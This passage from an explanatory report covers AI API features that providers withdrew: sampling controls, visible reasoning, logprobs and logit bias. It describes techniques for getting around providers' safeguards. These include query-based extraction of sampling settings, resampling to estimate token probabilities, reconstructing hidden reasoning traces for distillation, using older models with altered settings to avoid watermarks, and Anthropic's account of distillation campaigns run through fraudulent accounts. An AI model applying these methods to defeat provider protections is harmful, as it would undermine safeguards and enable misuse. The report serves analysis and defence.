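Naseh and colleagues needed about 10,000 queries to estimate the temperature and 5,000 to estimate top-p. Estimating top-k took from 700 queries, when $k$ was 30, to 20,000, when $k$ was 100 and the temperature was 0.8. On GPT-3, they estimated a temperature of 0.7 as 0.701. Estimation was harder for products that combined top-k with top-p, and in one test they estimated a $k$ of 40 as 35. Naseh and colleagues estimated that the worst case would take about 400,000 queries of five tokens each, which cost $0.80, $1, $4 or $40 depending on the version of GPT-3.

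Naseh and colleagues attacked only targets they had set up themselves, not commercial products. Their attack needs the model's probabilities for the top two tokens, which GPT-3's API returned at the time. For products that rely on prompts instead of fine-tuning, they suggest approximating those probabilities with the unmodified base model. They also tested a defence that threw off the attack's estimates of temperature and top-p by 0.1 on average, with little effect on text quality. On a model that accepts only default settings, the attack has no purpose because every product uses the same settings.

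### How the controls disappeared

Microsoft lists temperature and top-p as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models. In its sample response from o4-mini, both are 1, so the server samples from the model's own probabilities without excluding any tokens. Some later OpenAI models may have accepted custom values again before GPT-6 Astra, which does not allow them.

Anthropic moved in stages. Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5 told developers to set temperature or top-p but not both, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had allowed. The later steps come from Anthropic's release notes:

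| Date | Model or software | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Error if a request sets both temperature and top-p |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Error for non-default temperature, top-p or top-k |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | The same |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | The same |
| 20 August 2026 | Python SDK 1.0 | All three parameters removed |
| 7 October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Sampling parameters can return an error |

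Python programs call Claude through a package called the SDK. According to *Anthropic Python SDK 1.0 Migration*, a program that sets temperature, top-p or top-k through the new version raises an error itself and stops. Developers can still pass these settings to older models through a field for extra request data.

### The reasons on record

In its release notes, Anthropic gives no reason for the errors. It describes the parameters removed from the SDK as part of a "long-deprecated surface", a phrase it also uses for an obsolete way of requesting text. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5 的新特性*, the Chinese version of its guide to the model's new features, tells developers to delete the parameters and steer the model through the system prompt. The guide doesn't mention attacks or copying, and neither does Microsoft's list.

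The withdrawal looks more like a product decision than a security measure. Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 5's sampling controls in the same release as its manual thinking budgets, and developers now control thinking with a general "effort" setting. A provider trying to reduce leaks would probably also have fixed the temperature below Claude's default of 1, in line with Kaneko and Baldwin's results and Morris and colleagues' advice. At 1, a token's frequency across samples directly estimates the model's probability for it. Anthropic may still have had a security motive, but it hasn't stated one.

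### The watermark on older models

On 3 November 2026, Anthropic announced that three more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, now put its watermark in their text. The watermark is a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. According to the announcement, text from Sonnet 4.6 "might not carry it" if the request set temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives the same warning for Claude Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.7 and later models have no such warning.

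Many text watermarks work by skewing the random choice between tokens, and a temperature of zero leaves no random choice to skew. Anthropic doesn't explain how its watermark works, so the exception may have another cause. Someone who wants unmarked text has a better chance with an older model and altered settings, though Anthropic says heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can also leave text without a detectable mark.

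Anthropic doesn't connect the exception to the withdrawal. The errors began in April, while Anthropic's commitment under a European Union code of practice to mark new models from launch applies to models launched in the EU from 2 August.

### Failed requests and wrong records

Software that still sent the old settings stopped working. The company behind the code editor Cursor confirmed in a forum thread, *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, that Cursor was still sending a temperature to the new model through Amazon's cloud. One user's team had switched to Anthropic's own coding tool to try the model.

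OpenRouter silently ignores the three settings on Claude Opus 4.7, so the request succeeds and no error alerts the developer that the settings have no effect. A researcher who used OpenRouter to compare replies at temperatures of 0.2 and 1 would get both sets of replies at the same temperature.

Experiments can also end up with misleading records. EDSL is a library for running survey experiments on language models. A change proposed by johnjosephhorton, *Fix Anthropic temperature for newer Claude models*, would make it send a temperature of 1.0 to every Claude model released after Opus 4.6 but keep the user's chosen value in the saved parameters. Old code would run again, but a study recorded as using 0.5 would have run at 1.0.

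Users who need the same answer every time have lost the most. Naseh and colleagues calculated how rarely sampling repeats itself, as a way to tell it from greedy decoding. If the most likely token has a 99% probability at every position in a 50-token reply, the chance that 20 sampled replies all use that token throughout is about 0.004%. With a temperature of zero, all 20 would match if the server's scores never changed. Scores on commercial servers do change slightly, as Finlayson and colleagues found with gpt-3.5-turbo, so the repeatability users have lost was close, but not guaranteed.

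A fixed temperature of 1 keeps the model's natural variety, so people who want varied text have lost less. But they can't increase the variety, and developers of translation tools can't reduce it. A company that paid for the kind of tuning Naseh and colleagues priced at $63,000 can't use the resulting settings with a newer Claude model.

### Whether prompts or effort can replace them

Effort controls how much a model reasons. Anthropic presented it at the launch of Claude Opus 4.7 as a choice between more reasoning and faster replies, and its guide to Opus 5.5 calls it the control for "thinking depth, latency, and cost". Neither page describes effort as a control over randomness, though more thinking might make a model settle on the same answer more often.

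Prompts are a closer substitute for sampling controls. A writer can ask for ten different endings in one reply, and a developer can ask for a fixed wording. Anthropic recommends system prompt instructions but gives no measurements of how well they replace sampling controls. Temperature divides every logit gap by a known number and keeps the tokens in the same order, while an instruction changes the logits themselves by amounts the user can't predict. Prompts are therefore a poor substitute in an experiment, because changing the prompt also changes what the model is being asked.

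For short answers, resampling does better. Suppose a user sends the three-token prompt twice and keeps the answer only when both replies agree. Each answer's chance is then proportional to the square of its probability:

| Answer | Probability | Squared | Share of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.665 | 0.442 | 0.867 |
| "no" | 0.245 | 0.060 | 0.117 |
| "maybe" | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

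The last column is exactly what a temperature of 0.5 would give. Just over half the pairs agree, so each kept answer takes about four requests. The user can imitate a temperature of zero by taking the most common answer from 25 replies, which will be "yes" about 99% of the time, and can imitate top-k by discarding all but the $k$ most common answers. These methods don't work for long replies, because two samples will almost never match word for word.

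Fixing the temperature removes only the shortcuts, because attackers can still resample a prompt and count the replies. Claude Sonnet 5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and users can turn its thinking off. At those prices, 10,000 one-token replies to a 20-token prompt cost 50 cents. An attacker would need 3 million draws, costing $150, to have a good chance of seeing a one-in-a-million token. This works only if rate limits allow that many draws and the default top-p doesn't exclude such tokens.

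Estimating next-token probabilities by counting repeated samples is harder on Claude Opus 5.5, where users can't turn thinking off. The model writes a new reasoning trace before each answer, and the attacker pays for those tokens too. The frequencies then show how often the model reaches each answer across many traces, not the probability of the next token after the prompt.

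## Hidden reasoning and the checks on returned thinking blocks

Customers pay for the reasoning that Claude Opus 5.5 writes before an answer, but the API never returns that reasoning in its original form. Anthropic reduced the detail in stages. Anthropic returned the full trace from Claude Sonnet 3.7, then switched to summaries for the Claude 4 models. Customers who needed the full text from those models had to contact its sales team. The newest models return no readable reasoning unless the customer asks for a summary:

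| What the API returns by default | Claude models |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | Sonnet 3.7 |
| A summary | Claude 4 models, up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| No readable reasoning | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 models |

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summaries, and no setting returns the original reasoning. The response also contains the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer can't read but can send back with the next message so that the model can build on it.

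Hidden reasoning costs as much per token as visible text. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a reply with 9,500 tokens of reasoning and 500 tokens of text costs 40 cents, including 38 cents for the reasoning. Anthropic says that summarizing the reasoning prevents misuse. It recommends leaving out the summary mainly so that the answer starts to arrive sooner.

### Why a trace is worth more than an answer

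A student model trained on the question "What is 17 × 24?" and the answer "408" learns one fact. If the example also includes the steps (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408), the student can learn a method that works for other numbers.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) measures how much this matters. It compares small students trained on a teacher's original traces, on traces rewritten to make them poor training material, and on final answers alone. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on the harder MATH set:

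| Student and test | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

These gaps probably overstate what a provider gains by hiding traces. The final answer to such a problem is a number or a short expression, but a commercial model's visible reply often includes a worked solution. In Nie and colleagues' work, student models trained on such solutions achieved nearly all of their teacher's gain. A student model that learns to reply with only a number may also stop writing out steps it could already do.

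A provider could show customers rewritten reasoning traces instead of hiding the originals. In five of the six comparisons, the student model learned slightly more from rewritten traces than from final answers alone, so hiding the traces protects slightly better against distillation. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) also tests rewriting, with student models of up to 32 billion parameters. Its method aims to keep the information that a human reader needs.

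For some tasks, a trace is a poor substitute for the answer. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), student models trained only on reasoning about how to summarize a legal opinion often responded with more reasoning when asked for a summary. The researchers had to change the training setup to prevent this. Unlike a math trace, which usually contains its answer, a plan for a summary doesn't contain the summary, so a distiller would want both the trace and the answer.

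### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
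| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision, and later reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account, which may be too few to stand out. The companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

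Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and reports from other, unnamed companies in the industry. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these findings. It doesn't measure how much the data improved any of the three companies' models. Anthropic also uses the accusation to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

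Some press coverage went further than the post. The Hacker News (2026) described the extraction as illegal, and Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had alleged violations of corporate law. The post alleges breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and of its ban on commercial use in China. It calls distillation itself a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

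### How preserved thinking works

In September 2026, Anthropic began to restrict how customers could return encrypted reasoning. A customer's software normally resends the whole conversation with each new message, including the encrypted reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking blocks. The server decrypts the blocks and adds the reasoning to the model's input. Anthropic now checks that everything before each block, including the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages, has not changed since the model wrote that block.

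Suppose a shop's assistant has answered two questions and written a thinking block before each answer. The first block depends on the system prompt, the tools and the first question. The second also depends on the first answer and the second question. Before sending a third question, the shop's software might change something:

| Change | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| None | Valid | Valid |
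| Rewords the second question | Valid | Invalid |
| Rewords the first question | Invalid | Invalid |
| Edits the system prompt or the list of tools | Invalid | Invalid |

If a thinking block is invalid, the API rejects the request by default, and resending the same request produces the same error. A developer can instead tell the API to drop the block. Anthropic then also drops every later thinking block, and the model answers without the dropped reasoning.

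Anthropic gave a security reason for this change, but not for removing prefill. Its help article *Preserved thinking* says that altering earlier turns is a common technique in campaigns to extract a model's capabilities, especially its thinking. Anthropic adds that models trained through such extraction can gain dangerous abilities without its safeguards against misuse.

Two other limits apply even if the conversation is unchanged. Thinking blocks from newer models can be used only with certain other models, and blocks from some models can be used only in the account that produced them. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* developer documentation, the API drops a block that violates either limit and the request still succeeds, so developers can miss the loss unless they ask the API to report dropped blocks.

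On the Claude API, reasoning can usually pass to a more capable model but not to a less capable one. Claude Fable 5.2 can read thinking blocks from Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but the only other model that can read its blocks is Mythos 5.2, its restricted twin. Anthropic describes this restriction as a way to keep reasoning from reaching less capable models with weaker safeguards.

The account limit covers Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It prevents someone who obtains a shared or leaked transcript from using the reasoning inside it. It also makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue with saved transcripts in a new account. Accounts in the same parent organization are linked automatically and can use one another's blocks.

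### From new accounts to every account

Anthropic introduced the restrictions model by model:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 checks earlier turns for accounts created from 31 August |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 follows the same rule |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 follows it and ties blocks to the account |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 does the same |
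| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 check every account and tie blocks to it |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. This meant any undetected fraudulent account created before 31 August could avoid the check on Fable 5.1. The API recorded mismatches from older accounts but still gave the model the reasoning, unless the developer had opted in to enforcement.

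The date also meant that a company whose customers use their own API keys could test its software on an old account and see no errors, while customers with new accounts got errors immediately. Anthropic warned developers about this in its guide to Fable 5.1 and said it planned to check every account on future models.

### What breaks, and what it costs

According to Anthropic, the most common problem is probably client-side compaction. When a conversation gets long, the customer's software replaces the older turns with a summary and keeps the recent ones. The thinking blocks in the recent turns then fail the check because the text that came before them is gone. Similar failures occur when software adds a reminder to an earlier message, such as a note that the user can't see a tool's output, and removes it before the next request.

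A conversation can also fail without any change to the customer's code. Many agents get their tools from outside servers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that if a server's list of tools changes between requests, the change counts as an edit for Fable 5.2, unless the developer has locked the list in advance. Blocks from Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 aren't affected by such changes.

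Dropping blocks avoids the error but can make the model output more tokens. Anthropic says the increase can be significant but gives no figures. At Fable 5.2's prices, returning 5,000 tokens of earlier reasoning costs four cents, or a tenth of a cent if the server still has them cached. If the model has to redo that reasoning, generating another 5,000 tokens costs 20 cents.

Dropping a block also stops the server from using its cache for anything after that block. If 100,000 tokens follow, reading them costs 80 cents at the ordinary input price instead of two cents from the cache. Anthropic therefore recommends dropping blocks only as a temporary measure while developers fix their software.

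Customers who switch between models face the same drawbacks. A company might use Fable 5.2 to plan a job and Haiku 5.5 for the simple parts. Haiku gets the text of the plan but not the reasoning behind it. Fable can read its own reasoning again when the conversation returns to it, provided the company's software has kept the blocks. If a safety classifier declines a request to Fable 5.2 and an older model answers instead, that model also lacks Fable's reasoning, because none of the permitted replacements can read it.

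### The supported alternatives

Most of the alternatives add something to the end of the conversation instead of changing what came before:

| What developers did | What Anthropic supports instead |
|---|---|
| Summarized old turns in their own software | Compaction on Anthropic's server, which can keep the reasoning in recent turns |
| Inserted a reminder and later deleted it | A system message that the model sees for one turn but that stays in the history |
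| Edited the system prompt | A new system message later in the conversation |
| Changed the list of tools | A message that adds or removes tools |
| Deleted old tool results | Clearing them on the server |

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes the last of these. These features let a developer keep most of what client-side editing offered, though several are still in beta and some don't work on every cloud platform or model. They also lower the bill, because a history that only grows lets the server reuse its cache. Customers of Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything.

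A developer can still summarize a conversation in their own software and start again with only the summary and the new question. OpenRouter notes that this never fails the check, since it sends back no thinking blocks. But it also discards all the earlier reasoning. OpenRouter doesn't drop invalid blocks for its customers, and whether those blocks cause an error on Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles the request.

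### Refusals for reasoning extraction

Anthropic also restricts requests for the model to write its reasoning in the answer. Several recent models can refuse these requests and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists common triggers, including a scratchpad section before the answer and a field called "reasoning" in JSON output. Developers often use both in ordinary software to get more careful answers or to record how the model reached a decision.

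Developers can still ask for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a list of the actions the model took. But it isn't obvious where an explanation becomes a reproduction of the model's reasoning, and developers may find out only when requests are refused. Anthropic recommends no replacement model for this category, so they have to rewrite the prompt.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for these refusals even when the model produces no output. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that the category has few false positives, but it doesn't publish the false-positive rate. On Fable 5.2, a refused request with a 20,000-token prompt costs 16 cents. A refusal labelled as a cybersecurity risk is free if it comes before any output, because Anthropic doesn't charge for such refusals in categories where it finds more false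 positives.

### What the check can't stop

Preserved thinking protects the reasoning, but distillers can still train on the visible answers. Anthropic attributed about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and listed its targets as coding and tool use. An agent's code and tool calls have to be visible, because the customer's software runs them. A distiller can also run the code, discard the attempts that fail and train on the rest.

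DeepSeek's grading requests didn't depend on hidden reasoning either. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, and a developer can use such scores to train another model by trial and error. Anthropic says distillers also use Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks for such training. A provider has to recognize the customer or the pattern of requests to stop these uses. Anthropic has built classifiers for this, tightened its checks on educational and start-up accounts, and shared technical details of the campaigns with other AI companies.

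Distillers can also have a separate model write plausible reasoning that leads from a question to the teacher's published answer, and train the student on that in place of the missing reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) does this with answers from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It writes the reasoning in the style of the student's own model family and doesn't try to recover the teacher's own. It reports that an earlier method, Trace Inversion, produced better students than training on answers alone, and in some settings better students than training on the original traces. Trace Inversion did less well on coding, where the invented traces didn't match the expected style and format.

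*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains a single model to reconstruct reasoning from final answers, and it also works on answers from model families it wasn't trained on. These results weaken the case that hiding traces protects a model's abilities. Hiding the original traces still adds work and expense, because the distiller has to train the reconstruction model and generate new traces. Anthropic's articles on preserved thinking give no figures for how much distillation the check has prevented.

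### What customers can't inspect

Hiding the reasoning protects the model's abilities and also makes some attacks harder, since the attacks that Kaneko and Baldwin tested needed fewer queries when the trace was visible. But a customer who wants to know why an agent made a mistake now has at most a summary by another model, with no original to compare it with. If the summary leaves out the step where the agent misread an instruction, the customer may blame the wrong part of the prompt. On Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models that return summaries, the first few lines are more detailed, which Anthropic says is particularly useful for improving prompts.

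The customer also can't check the number of output tokens on the bill against the response, because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning but shows only a summary of it or none of it.

Thinking blocks can also contain private information. A company that stores conversations can search the visible text for a customer's address, but not the encrypted reasoning. Anthropic therefore tells developers who delete personal data from a conversation to delete every thinking block after the data first appeared, even if most of those blocks don't contain it.

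## What legitimate users lose without log-probabilities and logit bias

Customers who can't read a model's reasoning could once fall back on its scores, but many newer models don't return those either. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, listed what each model's API offered:

| Model | Released | Logprobs per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | None |
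| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025 and March 2026 | 5, in some configurations |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025 and February 2026 | None |
| All Claude models | | None |

Some uses of these scores have a good substitute, while others have none.

### Knowing when the model may be wrong

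A company that uses a language model to sort reviews into positive and negative may want a person to check the doubtful ones. Log-probabilities give the model's probability for the chosen label at no extra cost. Without them, the company can ask the model to state its confidence, or send each review several times and see how often the answers agree.

A model's stated confidence is coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B classify film reviews and give its confidence as a percentage. It used only eight different values, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% would require moving to the next available threshold, which sets aside 39.7%.

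With logprobs, the company can fill in the gaps between those values by averaging over the digits the model might have written. Suppose the model writes "95". For the first digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2. For the second, it gave 5 a probability of 0.7 and 0 a probability of 0.3. The average is 88 + 3.5, or 91.5. With this method, the company could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the reviews.

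The methods differ less when judged over all possible thresholds. The score below is the average accuracy as the user sets aside more and more of the least confident answers, and the cost is relative to asking for a label alone. Both are averages over four datasets:

| Method | Needs logprobs | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four replies | No | 0.68 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | No | 0.71 | 1.7 |
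| Probability of the label | Yes | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| Two guesses, each with a stated confidence | No | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| Average of four stated confidences | No | 0.73 | 6.8 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over digits | Yes | 0.74 | 1.7 |

A customer without logprobs can nearly match the best method by asking for two guesses, which costs about a third more. But 93% of the confidence scores from that method fell on five values, so there are still few thresholds to choose from.

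Comparisons like this also depend on where the token probabilities come from. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. It measured how often each method scored a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. Stated confidence reached 0.702. Token probabilities reached only 0.568 when computed with the answer placed after the bare question, but 0.757 with the prompt that had produced the answer. An API that returns logprobs with its replies gives users the probabilities from the original prompt, which did better here.

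Customers who use models to judge other models' writing may lose little without logprobs, because newer models may be better at stating their confidence. Researchers had usually recommended logprobs for this job. The older method, G-Eval, asks for a rating and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Hsiao instead asked for a true-or-false verdict with a stated confidence, warned the model that it had been overconfident before, and had it argue both sides first. As the judgments became more subjective, G-Eval held up better on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence held up better on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On a separate set of fact-checking tasks, the new prompt cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 9.1% to 3.3%. The evidence is only suggestive, since the comparison with logprobs covers four OpenAI models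 and one collection of summaries.

Repeated sampling is worst at detecting errors that a model makes consistently. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares ways to spot errors among answers the model assigned a probability of at least 95%. Agreement among repeated answers scored 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, hardly better than guessing. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens, did better, scoring 0.686 and 0.732. It is still a weak detector, but customers who see only text can't calculate it at all.

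Sampling also requires many calls on long tasks. An agent that draws ten samples at each of 50 steps needs 500 calls. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites this kind of overhead, along with the lack of logprobs, as a reason to test only methods that ask the model about its uncertainty.

### Benchmarks scored by likelihood

A multiple-choice benchmark can test a model without having it write an answer. The tester adds each option $y$ to the question $x$ and sums the logprobs of the option's tokens:

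$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = \sum_j \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

The option with the highest total log-probability, usually adjusted for length, counts as the model's answer. This requires scores for text that the tester supplies, which OpenAI's API returned when it allowed echo and logprobs together. A top-20 list covers only the most likely next tokens. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark for advanced maths, therefore scores open models by likelihood and closed models by the answers they write.

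Scoring some models by likelihood and others by their written answers can distort a ranking. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* and found that switching between the two methods changed a model's score by a median of 2.8 percentage points and by as much as 40.9. They could compare the methods on only eight of their ten models because they could not get logprobs for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

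Testers can avoid the mismatch by scoring every model on written answers, which are also closer to how people use models. But this method introduces its own errors. For example, one benchmark stopped each reply at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it reached an answer. Fixing this and removing the reasoning text before scoring raised Qwen3.6's result by 85.9 points. For most benchmarks, testers can still compare models fairly without logprobs, but they have to do more work on the scoring software.

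Linguists lose more. To find out whether a model has learned a rule of grammar, they compare the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old". *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tests whether they could instead ask the model which sentence is grammatical, and concludes that the model's answers don't reliably reflect what it has learned.

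### Steering words and labels

Developers used logit bias to restrict a reply to certain labels, and structured outputs do this at least as well. A schema can list "harmful" and "safe" as the only permitted answers, and it also works for labels that take several tokens.

A schema can't make one label more likely than another, though. Suppose a moderation tool uses greedy decoding and its owner prefers false alarms to missed harmful posts. A bias of 1.5 on "harmful" lowers the threshold for flagging a post from a 50% chance of being harmful, as judged by the model, to about 18%. With logprobs, the owner could apply the same threshold to the returned score. With neither, the owner has to describe the threshold in the prompt or sample the model repeatedly and count the answers. With 25 samples, an estimate of an 18% chance has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the tool would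 often misjudge posts near the threshold.

Banning words with logit bias was always awkward because the bias applies to tokens, not words. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park et al., 2026) used a list of 47 words and phrases that became between 74 and 102 different tokens, depending on the model. A customer can instead search the finished reply for banned words and request a new reply if any appear. If 30% of replies contain a banned word, this takes 1.4 requests on average. Retrying can also give better prose, since a token ban makes the model finish a sentence without the word it would have used next. But it doesn't suit an application that shows users the text as the model writes it.

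### Checking whether the model has changed

A provider can change a model without telling customers, and sometimes does so by accident. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. A customer could check for changes by running a benchmark every hour, but this is expensive and misses small changes.

Users can track logprobs to check whether a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that the letter "x" works as a test prompt. The user sends it repeatedly, requests one token in reply, and averages each returned token's logprob, then repeats the process later and compares the averages. If three tokens average −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 at first, and −0.44, −1.36 and −2.30 later, the mean absolute difference is 0.063. Logprobs vary a little between identical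 requests, so the test randomly reassigns the replies to two groups many times. If these groups rarely differ by as much as the original ones, the model or the way the provider runs it has probably changed.

The method could detect a single step of further training on one example. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year. Two text-based tests were less accurate and would cost $146 and $332.

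Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. None of the 37 involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

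Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned logprobs, so the same group looked for a cheap test that uses only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. At a temperature near zero, the model may return either token, but even the slightest change to the model breaks the tie. A shift of 0.1 between the two logits changes the odds from 50–50 to only about 52–48 at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature of 0.01 it makes the model return one of the tokens more than 99.99% of the time.

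The test uses five such prompts with three replies to each. If nothing has changed and the ties are exact, the three replies to a prompt agree a quarter of the time, so the chance of agreement on all five prompts is about one in a thousand. On a benchmark of small changes to open models, the method scored 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5. It would cost $2.20 a year, about 16 times as much as tracking logprobs. The best earlier text-based test scored 0.88 at a cost of $67. Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. Together AI had announced one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a newer and larger one.

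This substitute depends on other features that providers have withdrawn. It needs a temperature close to zero, which GPT-6 Astra and newer Claude models don't allow. It also needs access to the first token the model writes, so it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. A customer of a model without logprobs, temperature control or visible reasoning has to go back to slower and more expensive tests.

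### Checking which model answered

A provider might also replace the advertised model with a cheaper one from the start, or for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to test for this using the text of the replies, without logprobs from the provider or control over sampling. The auditor runs the advertised model on their own computer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each reply. This requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use the test on a closed model.

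Even with logprobs, an auditor can't treat every mismatch as fraud, because honest providers can use different computing environments. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared logprobs for the same text across such environments.

When an API returns only text, an auditor can estimate some of the missing probabilities by sampling. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) does this to test whether one model derives from another. The estimates' correlation with the true values was 0.71 with one sample per passage, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16. The test pools millions of passages, so it can tolerate large errors in each estimate, but checking one short reply would need far more samples.

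Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that the last-layer extraction method also makes providers more accountable. In the four-token model described earlier, the last layer confines all possible logits to a plane. Changing a hidden system prompt moves the logits within that plane, while retraining the last layer usually changes the plane. An auditor can therefore distinguish some kinds of update, which logprob tracking can't do. However, retraining only the lower layers would leave the plane unchanged. For a model that is 4,096 wide, a check takes about 1,000 queries once the auditor has the last layer. OpenAI's March 2024 change ended such checks on its API, because they need the same combination of logprobs and logit bias as the attack.

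A provider could instead prove which model it ran. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes that the provider publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. After each reply, the provider proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation match the commitment, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

By default, a provider can skip just under half of the computation and still pass. If it skips half or more, each random sample has at least an even chance of landing on a skipped part, so the chance that 105 samples all miss is at most $2^{-105}$. A provider that made $2^{64}$ attempts would have at most a $2^{-41}$ chance of passing once. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth takes more than six times as many samples. Proving a reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about seven and a half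 minutes on one GPU, but checking a proof of that size takes only about ten milliseconds.

Customers learn more from Song's method than from a shift in logprobs, and it doesn't expose any scores. But the provider has to agree to use it, and the first version doesn't cover APIs that return logprobs or let users choose sampling settings. The method replaces logprobs only for auditing providers.

### Safety research

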